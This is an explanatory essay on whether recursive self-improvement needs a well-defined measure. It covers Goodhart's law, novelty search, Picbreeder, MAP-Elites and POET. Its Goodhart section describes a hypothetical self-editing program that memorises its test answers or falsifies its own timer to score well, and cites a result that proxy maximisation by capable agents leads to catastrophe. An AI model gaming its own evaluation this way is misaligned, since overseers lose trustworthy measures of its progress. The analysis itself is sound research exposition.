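# Can recursive self-improvement proceed without a well-defined measure of improvement?

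## What would it mean for a system to improve itself without a measure of improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself and the changes it keeps help it make further improvements. In the strong sense, the system gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. The idea was theoretical for decades, but researchers now build partial versions of it, such as agents that rewrite their own source code, language models that train on their own answers, and programs that search for new algorithms. Most of these systems use a score to decide which changes to keep, but it is not obvious that they need one.

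Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, define a system as improving itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" means better according to some evaluator. An evaluator can be almost anything that judges a candidate's quality, such as a proof checker, a human rater or a language model. By this definition, a system can't improve itself without an evaluator. The definition leaves open how precise the evaluator has to be, and whether a process with no apparent evaluator could still produce something that an outsider would call better.

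The argument that made the idea famous also relies on a comparison. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

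In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that Good's argument takes intelligence to be a real property, one that some systems have more of than others. He then rebuilt the argument without that assumption. His version needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of G is proportionately better at creating systems with G, and another capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming skill and H a particular kind of reasoning. This version doesn't require a single measure of intelligence, but G must still be comparable between systems, and the link between G and H must actually hold.

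### The loop and its parts

In each round of the loop, an improver proposes a change, an evaluator judges it, and the system keeps or discards it. The next round starts from whatever the system kept. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the whole mechanism, including the judging. It helps to separate the part that proposes changes from the part that judges them, because a system can rewrite one without changing the other.

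This need not happen inside a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts an arrangement of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers as recursive if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that "we are not there yet".

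People often confuse three results of such a loop: a better product, gains that accumulate, and a better improver. For a baker who experiments with bread, the first is one good loaf, the second is a recipe book in which each recipe starts from the last successful one, and the third is a baker who has learned how to run trials and now gets further with each bag of flour. A loop can keep producing better products and accumulating gains for years without getting any better at experimenting.

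In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement as getting better at getting better. By this definition, buying more memory does not qualify, but engineering a faster kind of memory would. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. The gains stop because a correct optimiser leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so the faster copy applies the same optimisations as the slower one.

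Recent papers turn the distinction into separate tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes tests of whether the system acts better, whether its new training procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "positive recursive gain" as its criterion, meaning that a successor achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Showing such a gain requires a swap test, in which the old and new improvers start from identical systems with equal budgets.

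Each of these tests makes a comparison, so each needs a measure, but that measure can be outside the loop. A loop's development signal is the score that guides which changes it proposes and accepts. An audit is an evaluation that played no part in choosing those changes. A loop can run without a development signal, but without an audit nobody can show that it improved anything.

### Explicit, fixed, faithful

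"Well-defined measure" combines three properties. A measure is explicit if someone has written it down precisely enough for a clerk or a computer to apply it. It is fixed if it stays the same in every round of improvement. It is faithful if it tracks what people want from the system. A driving test is explicit and changes little from year to year, but it is faithful only to the extent that the people who pass it drive safely. An experienced tea taster's judgement can be faithful without being explicit, because the taster may pick the better leaf every time and still be unable to state the rule.

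A machine's measure of improvement can also be explicit without being fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose evaluators change along with the agents they grade. The search runs in epochs, and one evaluator stays frozen within each epoch. Between epochs, a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on an anchor, a fixed external reference such as a set of mathematical proofs graded by humans. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator. The measure used to grade agents can therefore change, but each change is still tested against a fixed reference.

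Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had no fitness function, meaning no rule that ranks programs and decides which may reproduce. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, describes how Ray placed one self-copying program in a block of computer memory, allowed copying errors, and had the operating system remove older programs when the memory filled. The programs nonetheless evolved to copy themselves faster. Short parasitic programs appeared that could reproduce only with the help of longer hosts, followed by hosts that resisted them. Every run eventually settled into a state where only neutral variations emerged. Taylor writes that success in Tierra depends on how quickly a program can copy itself. Selection therefore followed a criterion from the start, although nobody had written it down and it shifted as the neighbouring programs changed. There was no intended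 goal for this criterion to match, because nobody wanted anything in particular from the programs.

"Improving without a well-defined measure" can therefore mean improving without an explicit measure, a fixed one, or a faithful one, and these differ greatly in difficulty. Tierra worked without an explicit measure, and many systems work without a fixed one. Anyone who hopes to use the result should worry about lacking a faithful one. Even with faithful measures, it may be unclear which version of a system to keep. Yampolskiy notes that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so two versions of a general-purpose system can each be better than the other at something. Someone then has to decide how to weigh the measures.

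### What can decide in place of a score

A system can decide which changes to keep by scoring them on a fixed test or by comparing them with rivals. A tennis ladder, for example, ranks players by who beat whom, without anyone having to define good tennis. Each match has a definite result, but what that result shows about a player's skill depends on the opponent, so the champion of a weak club may be a poor player.

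Novelty search is an algorithm that rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. Its scoring formula never changes, but a candidate that scores highly the first time scores nothing the second, because the record of past candidates now includes it.

A minimum condition for survival is looser still. On a shopping street, any shop that pays its rent stays open, and the landlord doesn't reward shops for doing better than that, so very different shops can persist side by side.

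A system can also rely on learned or self-issued judgement. A novelist, for example, rereads a draft and keeps the sentences that sound right, relying on taste formed by reading other people's books. The novelist can recognise qualities that no test captures, but the standard drifts whenever their taste does.

Finally, there may be no selection at all. In an isolated village, some surnames spread over the generations and others die out purely because of who happens to have children, even though no name is better than another.

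### One program under three rules

Suppose a program has a sorter, which puts lists of numbers in order, and an editor, which copies the whole program with one change to either the sorter or the editor itself. A rule then determines whether the copy replaces the current version. The editor proposes the same four changes, in the same order, under three different rules. The first, a fixed test, keeps a copy if it sorts ten preset lists correctly and faster than the current version. The second, a novelty rule, keeps a copy if it prints something for those ten lists that no earlier version printed. The third is a coin toss.

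| Proposed change | Fixed test | Novelty rule | Coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use a faster sorting method | keep | discard (same output) | even chance |
| 2. Print the largest number first | discard (wrong order) | keep | even chance |
| 3. Memorise the answers to the ten lists and return any other list unsorted | keep (fastest yet) | discard (output seen before) | even chance |
| 4. Make the editor check that a change will run before proposing it | discard (no time saved) | discard (same output) | even chance |

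Under the fixed test, the system ends with the best score but a program that cannot sort an eleventh list. The test also rejects change 4, the only one that would have made later rounds more productive, because it doesn't make the sorter faster. Under the novelty rule, the system ends with a program that sorts backwards. If the rule had compared running times instead of printed output, it would have kept changes 1 and 3, as the fixed test did. The choice of what counts as a difference therefore helps determine which changes are kept, much as a measure would.

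Accepting edits by coin toss still selects for programs whose editor runs, even though nobody specified that condition, because the others can't continue. Most random edits to a program do damage. If half of all edits stop the program from running and the coin accepts edits half the time, each round has a one in four chance of ending the process, and the chance of still having a working program after ten rounds is about 6%.

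In experiments with self-modifying code described in *Computational Life* (2024), researchers put random programs, none of them able to copy itself, into environments with no explicit ranking. Self-copying programs tended to arise anyway through random interaction and self-modification, although they never appeared in one very simple language where they were possible.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit test to such a system, which started with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each. When two programs meet, the computer joins their code, runs it, and writes the result back over both, so a program spreads only if its own instructions copy it onto its partner. The test checks whether a program correctly evaluates a given polynomial on three inputs. A program that passes is always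 eligible to meet another, before any penalty for slow running, while one that fails has a 30% chance of being eligible.

The first copiers to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the population solved fewer polynomial tasks, even though the test favoured programs that solved them. A more compact copier that needed only a few bytes later took over, and task-solving code grew in the space it left free. With the test switched off, the compact copier still took over, but more slowly. Programs were therefore selected throughout for copying themselves, a criterion no one had written down, while the written test influenced how the system evolved. The compact copier is also a modest example of one retained change making later ones possible, but it was not a better improver, because mutations were as blind as before.

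### Goodhart's law

The program that memorised its ten answers is an example of Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities used them for control. Marilyn Strathern's familiar general version is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. In a self-improving loop, the measure is a proxy, a quantity that the loop can compute and raises in place of what people actually want.

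Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. The mildest, which they call regressional, requires only a noisy score. If the score is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal, then selecting the highest scores selects for lucky noise as well as quality. When G and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average in G. True quality still rises, but by less than the score, and this happens with any inexact measure.

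Extremal failure is more serious. It occurs when selection reaches cases where the score no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Among programs that sort correctly, a faster one is more useful, but selecting for speed produced a program that does not sort. Causal failure occurs when someone acts on the measure directly, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. A self-editing program with access to its own stopwatch could similarly change the recorded time without running any faster. In adversarial failure, other agents respond to the measure for their own purposes. The stock example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

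Imperfect measures can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises both their usefulness and their danger. If an agent's capabilities are limited enough, an imperfect proxy can still raise performance above its present level. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will bring about catastrophe, unless the proxy's description carries an astronomical amount of information. This is a particular problem for recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to raise capability. A proxy that worked well in the early rounds may fail in later ones even if nobody changes it.

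For any system that improves itself, then, the evidence has to show what the system actually selects for, whatever its designers wrote down or left out, and whether its gains build on one another.

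## Can a search that rewards only novelty make progress?

Goodhart's law is about scores that stop tracking the goal, but a score can also mislead a search while measuring the goal correctly. Suppose a robot must reach the exit of a maze, and its score is how close it gets. A robot at the exit gets the highest possible score, so the best score does mean reaching the goal. But suppose also that a dead end runs up to the wall beside the exit, while the correct route first leads away. Robots that enter the dead end score well, and robots on the correct route score badly until they have covered most of it. A search that always builds on its best scorers will get stuck in the dead end, a problem researchers call deception.

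An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them with a fitness function, and produces new candidates by copying the high scorers with random changes. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. Their example of deception is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls and lets go only if the wearer first pushes both fingers further in. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate state that leads to the solution but may look nothing like it. A fitness function may not reward stepping stones, and the more ambitious the goal, the harder they are to identify in advance. Some older remedies keep the population varied but still select by the same fitness function. Others set a sequence of easier goals, which requires an expert who already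 knows the stepping stones.

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy, which they first published in 2008, was novelty search, which leaves the goal out of the scoring altogether.

### How novelty search works

The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For the maze robot, it is the coordinates where the robot stops. It does not include the route or the wiring of the robot's controller. The experimenter also chooses a way to measure the distance between two descriptors.

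The algorithm then scores each candidate x by its sparseness, which is the mean distance from x to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared. Without the archive, the search could reward candidates for returning to places it had already visited and abandoned.

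This example uses k = 2 and straight-line distance (the original maze experiments squared it). The exit is at (9, 3), behind a wall. The archive holds three earlier stopping points: the start, at (0, 0), and two spots in a dead end below the exit, at (8, 0) and (10, 0). Three new robots have just run.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Sparseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
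| A | (9, 0), in the dead end | 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0), having never moved | 9.5 | 0 and 5 | 2.5 |
| C | (4, 3), in a side passage | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |

A fitness-based search would breed from A. Novelty search breeds from C and ranks even B, which did nothing, above A. If C then enters the archive, the next robot to stop at (4, 3) has neighbours at distances 0 and 5 and scores 2.5, half the previous reward for stopping there.

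The search uses novelty as its development signal and does not use the distance to the exit. Someone still has to audit it by checking whether a robot has reached the exit, because otherwise the search would continue past the solution.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. A neural network controlled the robot, and an algorithm called NEAT evolved the network, starting very small and gradually adding nodes and connections. The researchers ran NEAT with identical settings but scored robots by closeness to the goal, by novelty, or with a random number. Each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation was one robot's attempt at the maze. They later repeated the hard maze experiment with two outer walls removed, and again with the walls restored but a different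 descriptor.

| Condition | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, mean evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Hard maze with the fitness value as descriptor, runs solved | 11 of 40 | as above | as above |

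In the hard maze, selecting parents by fitness score worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search's near-perfect result shows that NEAT could produce a suitable network, so the fitness-based search failed because of what its score rewarded. The random control also shows that novelty search does more than vary networks at random. Most random changes to a network lead to one of a few common behaviours, such as getting stuck in the same corner, and selecting for novelty pushes the population away from them.

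The second experiment gave a simulated two-legged robot 15 seconds to walk as far as it could in three dimensions. Its controller received only two signals, one for each foot touching the ground. Early candidates fell over, and a fitness score based on distance favoured those that fell furthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. The descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on movements of fewer than four steps.

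The biped search did not reward distance directly, but its result was not fully independent of that goal, because the descriptor was built from the same positions as the fitness score. Once the archive contains many ways of falling near the start, walking some distance is one of the few ways left to do something new. The descriptor also squared the robot's displacement, which made a long walk stand out even more.

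Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, later tested whether the advantage depended on one hand-drawn maze. They generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each, evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Ignoring the goal helped novelty search deal with deception, and it solved significantly more mazes than fitness or random selection did. It also made better use of extra generations. All three methods got worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps.

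### The knowledge in the walls and the descriptor

With two walls gone, the robot could leave the maze and wander across empty ground. Inside a closed maze, a robot that keeps hitting walls soon runs out of new places to stop, so learning to steer around them is rewarded. Outside, a slightly different heading leads to a new spot every time, so robots can score well without learning anything about mazes. The drop from 39 successes in 40 to 5 in 100 therefore shows how much the search had depended on the walls. They ruled out most of the novelty that had nothing to do with finding the exit, although they gave no information about where it was. Fitness did no better in the open maze, with two successes to novelty's five, and the difference was not statistically significant.

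In the other limiting case, the maze kept its walls and the descriptor was a single number, the robot's distance from the goal. Two robots then count as the same if they stop at the same distance from the goal, even if one is in a dead end and the other is halfway along the correct route. Once the archive contains the first, the second gets a low novelty score, and the search may never build on it. With this descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in 11 runs, which was better than using the same distance as a fitness score but far worse than using the stopping point as the descriptor.

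Merging behaviours isn't harmful in itself. Lehman and Stanley also laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with a four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 behaviours, the search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure, and finer grids made little difference to performance. The search also solved the maze without a significant loss of performance when the descriptor had 400 numbers, recording 200 points along each robot's path. A coarse grid preserves the stepping stones because it merges only neighbouring places, whereas the distance-to-goal descriptor merges places that are far apart and lead to different later behaviours.

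*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) made that idea precise by considering how likely each candidate's descendants are to reach each level of fitness after a given number of mutations. Treating two candidates as the same is safe when these probabilities match, because exploring both would be redundant. When the probabilities differ, merging the candidates makes the search space smaller but may discard the more promising one. Calculating these probabilities for a realistic problem would require already knowing the solution, so the designer of a descriptor has to guess. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, the designer must know which features of behaviour affect fitness but need not know how. For the maze, the designer must know that position matters but need not know which positions lie on the route.

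This is less knowledge than a good fitness function needs, but it is still knowledge about the goal. *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further, concluding that what novelty search explores, and the variety it achieves, depend on the practitioner's beliefs. Some researchers have tried to reduce that dependence by deriving descriptors automatically, for example from a robot's sensor readings and motor commands, but a general descriptor may include much irrelevant information. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task, so its experiments add a fitness objective.

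Another response is to set a minimum requirement. In minimal-criterion novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, a candidate that fails the requirement gets a novelty score of zero, and the others compete on novelty as before. In the maze with missing walls, for instance, a robot that stops outside could score zero. The requirement works like the rent in the earlier shopping street example, except that novelty decides which shops do best among those that can pay it. Someone must still write the requirement, and a badly chosen one brings deception back.

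Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tested a version of novelty search that sets a minimum fitness at the median of the current generation. It did better than pure novelty search in mazes with little deception and worse in highly deceptive ones, where robots on the correct route may fall below the minimum.

### Pictures that people chose

Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures, had no common target either. It shows a user 15 images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions. The user picks the ones they like, and the program mutates their networks to make the next 15. Users can publish a result for others to evolve further. By May 2012 the site had over 8,000 published images, including recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. A picture of a skull emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent,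 a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't trying to make a skull.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley turned six Picbreeder images into explicit targets. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and the same kind of picture-drawing network as the website, but replaced the human user with a score for how closely a candidate's pixels matched the target. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) gives the results of 20 runs for each image.

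| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Mean generations when matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The failed runs had up to 30,000 generations. Even the successful runs produced clumsy copies, which averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections, compared with seven of each in the original Crescent, because the search had improved the match one patch at a time.

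Woolley argues, against the objection that the pixel score was crude, that a stricter score would have made things worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a stricter score would penalise them more. The researchers also checked the score itself by supplying the correct network for the Simple image and letting only its five connection strengths evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

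The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a target can be a bad guide to the steps that lead to it. It is weaker evidence that searching without a target works better, because the two searches were judged by different tests. Picbreeder's users could stop at any picture they liked, whereas the automated search had to produce one particular picture, chosen after someone had already found it. Similarly, a bridge player always receives some hand of 13 cards, but could deal for a lifetime without seeing the same hand again. Woolley acknowledges that NEAT discovered the Skull only once, and that users who arrive at the site wanting a specific image often leave frustrated. He argues, reasonably, that an evolutionary algorithm deserves credit for producing interesting things in general, but that is a different standard of success from producing a chosen picture.

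Picbreeder also had an evaluator. People judged every generation, using what they had learned about faces and symmetry over a lifetime. Their standard was highly selective, though it was not explicit and could change along the way. A user could start out liking a curve and end up pursuing an eye. In a later experiment on the deceptive maze, Woolley let a person pick promising behaviours and used novelty search to generate variations on them. This combination found solutions significantly faster than novelty search alone, so human judgement was adding information that novelty lacked.

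### Is novelty itself an objective?

Novelty search scores candidates with a fixed formula and breeds from the highest scorers. One could fairly call that score its objective, in which case these experiments compare two objectives and don't test search without one.

Lehman and Stanley reply that, in their field, an objective describes a region of the search space where the search should go. Novelty does not specify such a region; it depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and is largely unrelated to the task the experimenter wants solved. They add that calling every incentive an objective hides differences between kinds of search.

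They are right about the difference, and it explains why novelty search escapes the dead end. But the reply concerns targets, and a search without a target can still rely on a measure. Novelty search has an explicit measure, and Lehman and Stanley themselves describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones and say its metric "must be fitted to the domain". The measure isn't faithful to the task and isn't meant to be. It helps to the extent that unfamiliar behaviour, as the descriptor defines it, tends to lie on the way to the goal.

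*Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. That would be useful because no one can sample behaviours directly. An algorithm can only change a network's structure and connection strengths, and sampling networks uniformly doesn't sample their behaviours uniformly.

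If the analysis is right, success depends heavily on how much of the behaviour space counts as a solution. For example, a robot might have to stop within five units of an exit in the corner of a square room 100 units wide. That zone covers about 0.2% of the floor, so a uniform sampler would need about 500 tries on average to hit it. If the walls were removed and the robot could roam over an area 100 times as large, the average would rise to about 50,000. Lehman and Stanley's open maze shows much the same effect.

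Uniform sampling doesn't explain everything, though. If the descriptor is distance from the exit, the winning zone takes up about 3.5% of the possible values instead of 0.2%, so a uniform sampler would find the exit more easily. But in the experiment, that descriptor cut the number of successes from 39 to 11. The model describes where the search ends up after a long time, but whether the search can get there depends on whether the descriptor preserves the stepping stones.

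A uniform sampler also has no mechanism for staying near a good solution once it has found one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) argues that novelty search explores well but cannot exploit the rewards it finds. Lehman and Stanley accept the point and suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and then an ordinary objective to refine it.

The study by Gomes and colleagues supports combining novelty with fitness. They compared several scoring methods on six mazes, the kind of task that made novelty search well known, with 30 runs per maze. The best results came from giving novelty and fitness equal weight, or from treating them as separate objectives and keeping candidates that offered a good trade-off. Both methods solved the mazes significantly more often than novelty or fitness alone. Keeping the objectives separate also explored the space almost as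 evenly as pure novelty search did. In the weighted method, raising the weight on novelty to 75% removed most of the benefit.

There is less evidence that fitness alone beats novelty. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task* (Riley, 2015), an undergraduate course project, found that fitness easily beat novelty on a simplified walking robot. But the fitness runs had populations of 100 and the novelty runs had populations of 10, with 15 generations each, so fitness had ten times as many attempts. The result fits the expectation that novelty helps little when a task isn't very deceptive, but can't establish it.

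### A solved maze and a better searcher

All of these experiments measure whether a search reaches a solution, and how quickly. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense would also require the search to get better at searching. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the improver was NEAT's procedure for mutating and recombining networks, which ran with the same settings throughout. A swap test between the early and late improvers would therefore compare a procedure with itself. The runs did accumulate gains, since each new network descended from earlier ones and the archive recorded where the search had been. But the experiments did not measure improver gain.

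The population might still become easier to improve even though the mutation procedure stays the same. Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful or varied offspring. Under novelty search, a network whose mutated copies behave in many different ways is more likely to have offspring that score well, so evolvable networks should spread although nobody scores evolvability. This is easy to understand early on, when the first lineage to reach an unexplored area can fill it. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that selection for evolvability continues even after the population has reached the limits of the behaviour space. If so, selection for novelty indirectly improves part of what generates new candidates. However, it favours variety only in the chosen descriptor, and a network whose offspring scatter widely across one maze may be no better a starting point for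 learning to walk.

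## What do quality-diversity and open-ended systems select for?

Novelty search selects candidates for being different, regardless of how well they perform, so it can discard good ones. Quality-diversity algorithms also select for performance, but they compare each candidate only with others that behave similarly. A candidate can therefore be kept even if it performs worse than candidates that behave differently.

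### MAP-Elites on a four-cell grid

The simplest of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, then divides each feature's range into intervals, whose combinations form the cells of a grid. After placing some random candidates in their cells, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, makes a randomly changed copy of its candidate, and measures the copy's features and performance. It places the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the candidate already there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

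Suppose the candidates are designs for a walking robot, performance is speed, and the features are height and weight, each split into two intervals.

| Candidate | Origin | Cell | Speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | random | short, light | 5 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | random | tall, heavy | 1 | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | altered copy of 1 | short, light | 4 | discarded, slower than 1 |
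| 4 | altered copy of 2 | tall, light | 2 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | altered copy of 4 | short, light | 6 | replaces 1 |
| 6 | altered copy of 5 | tall, heavy | 3 | replaces 2 |

A search that kept only the fastest design would have discarded candidate 2 immediately, and with it the line that led to candidate 5, the fastest robot in the table. MAP-Elites uses an explicit score, but it compares robots only within each cell instead of ranking the whole population, so a robot with speed 2 survives in one cell while a robot with speed 5 loses its place in another. Because the algorithm picks parents at random from the grid, the slow robot is as likely to have offspring as any faster robot in the grid.

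In one of Mouret and Clune's tests, small neural networks had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. The features were a network's connection cost and its modularity, or how far it divided into separate clusters. Over 20 runs per method, with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary search. Its best network also performed better, even though the conventional search selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found long paths through distant parts of the grid.

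A single best score doesn't describe a whole grid. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, therefore add up the best performance in every cell:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here Qᵢ is the highest performance found in cell i, and an empty cell counts as zero. The robot grid above scores 6 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 11. Finding any short, heavy robot with a speed of 1 would add as much to this total as raising the top speed from 6 to 7. The score therefore sets how much variety counts relative to quality, and the user changes that weighting by making the grid's cells smaller or larger.

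MAP-Elites can fill every cell of its grid and still score poorly. Pugh and colleagues ran it on a maze task with a grid of 1,024 cells, where a perfect score was 1,024,000. Most runs scored above 950,000, but three of the 20 ended at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs had filled every cell, but many cells held robots that just drove around inside a dead end.

The choice of features mattered more on two harder mazes. One feature recorded which compass direction the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, and another where it stopped. Every method that searched by direction alone made less progress through these mazes than an ordinary search for closeness to the exit, while every method that used the stopping point made more. On the hardest maze, searching by stopping point even produced a better collection of robots for the different directions than searching by direction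 did. A local score can therefore leave a search stuck, just as a global one can.

### POET and the supply of new problems

A grid eventually runs out of empty cells, and the task stays the same. Open-ended algorithms try to get past these limits by creating new tasks along with new solutions. The best-known early example is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET keeps a set of simulated obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and a random network.

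At intervals, POET takes courses whose walkers already score at least 200 and alters them, for instance by raising the stumps or widening the gaps. It then tests the parent course's walker on the new course and rejects the course if the walker scores below 50, because it is probably too hard to learn from, or above 300, because it is too easy. Among the remaining courses, POET gives priority to unfamiliar ones. When there are more than 20 active courses, POET removes the oldest one.

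POET trains each walker on its own course and regularly tries it on the others' courses. If it outperforms the current walker on one of those courses, it replaces that walker there. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET started a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and, after several hundred rounds, learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

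About half of the attempts to replace a resident succeeded. In control runs without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. When fresh networks were trained directly on three hard courses, their best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 required for a solution. These networks had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

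Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a curriculum that made a course gradually harder until it matched one that POET had solved. The curriculum usually fell short on the harder courses. This is good evidence that the detours helped, but the comparison favours POET in two ways. As with the pictures from Picbreeder, the researchers chose the targets from among POET's successes. They also gave the curriculum as much training as POET used along the successful line of ancestors, which leaves out POET's training on branches that contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

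POET thus combines several criteria. Its walking score is a fixed, explicit measure that rewards forward movement, with small deductions for tilting and using the motors. The difficulty filter has fixed limits, but which courses pass depends on the current walkers. The preference for unfamiliar courses depends on what POET has already produced. Gains build on one another, since a walker from one course can become the starting point for training on another. However, the training method and the rules for altering courses stay the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the system got better at learning.

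### Counting new challenges

If a system invents its own tasks, a rising score on any one of them is little evidence of whether it is still inventing. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called ANNECS, which counts the novel environments that a system creates and eventually solves. To count, a new environment must also be neither too easy nor too hard for any agent produced so far in the run.

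Enhanced POET also changed how the algorithm judges novelty. The original compared hand-picked properties such as stump height, which apply only to obstacle courses. The new version runs all current and past walkers on a course and ranks them by performance. A walker that holds one leg high may come last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, and first among tall stumps. If the ranking on a course is unusual, the course probably poses a different kind of challenge. This method needed about 82% more computation than the hand-picked properties to get similar results on the original courses, but it works for terrain of any shape, so the researchers could use small neural networks to generate the landscape.

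The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because its few kinds of obstacle limited the variety of courses. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, although a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve. They still expect the count to level off eventually, because obstacle courses can only vary so much.

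ANNECS is not a fully independent check, because it uses the same kind of difficulty filter that determines which environments enter the run. It also counts major and minor new challenges equally, as long as they pass the filter and the system solves them.

### A language model's idea of interesting

An agent can make measurable progress at each step by learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four. *OMNI*, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), tries to avoid such trivial tasks by using a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. The reasoning is that a search can exploit any formula for interestingness written so far, whereas language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about what is interesting or dull.

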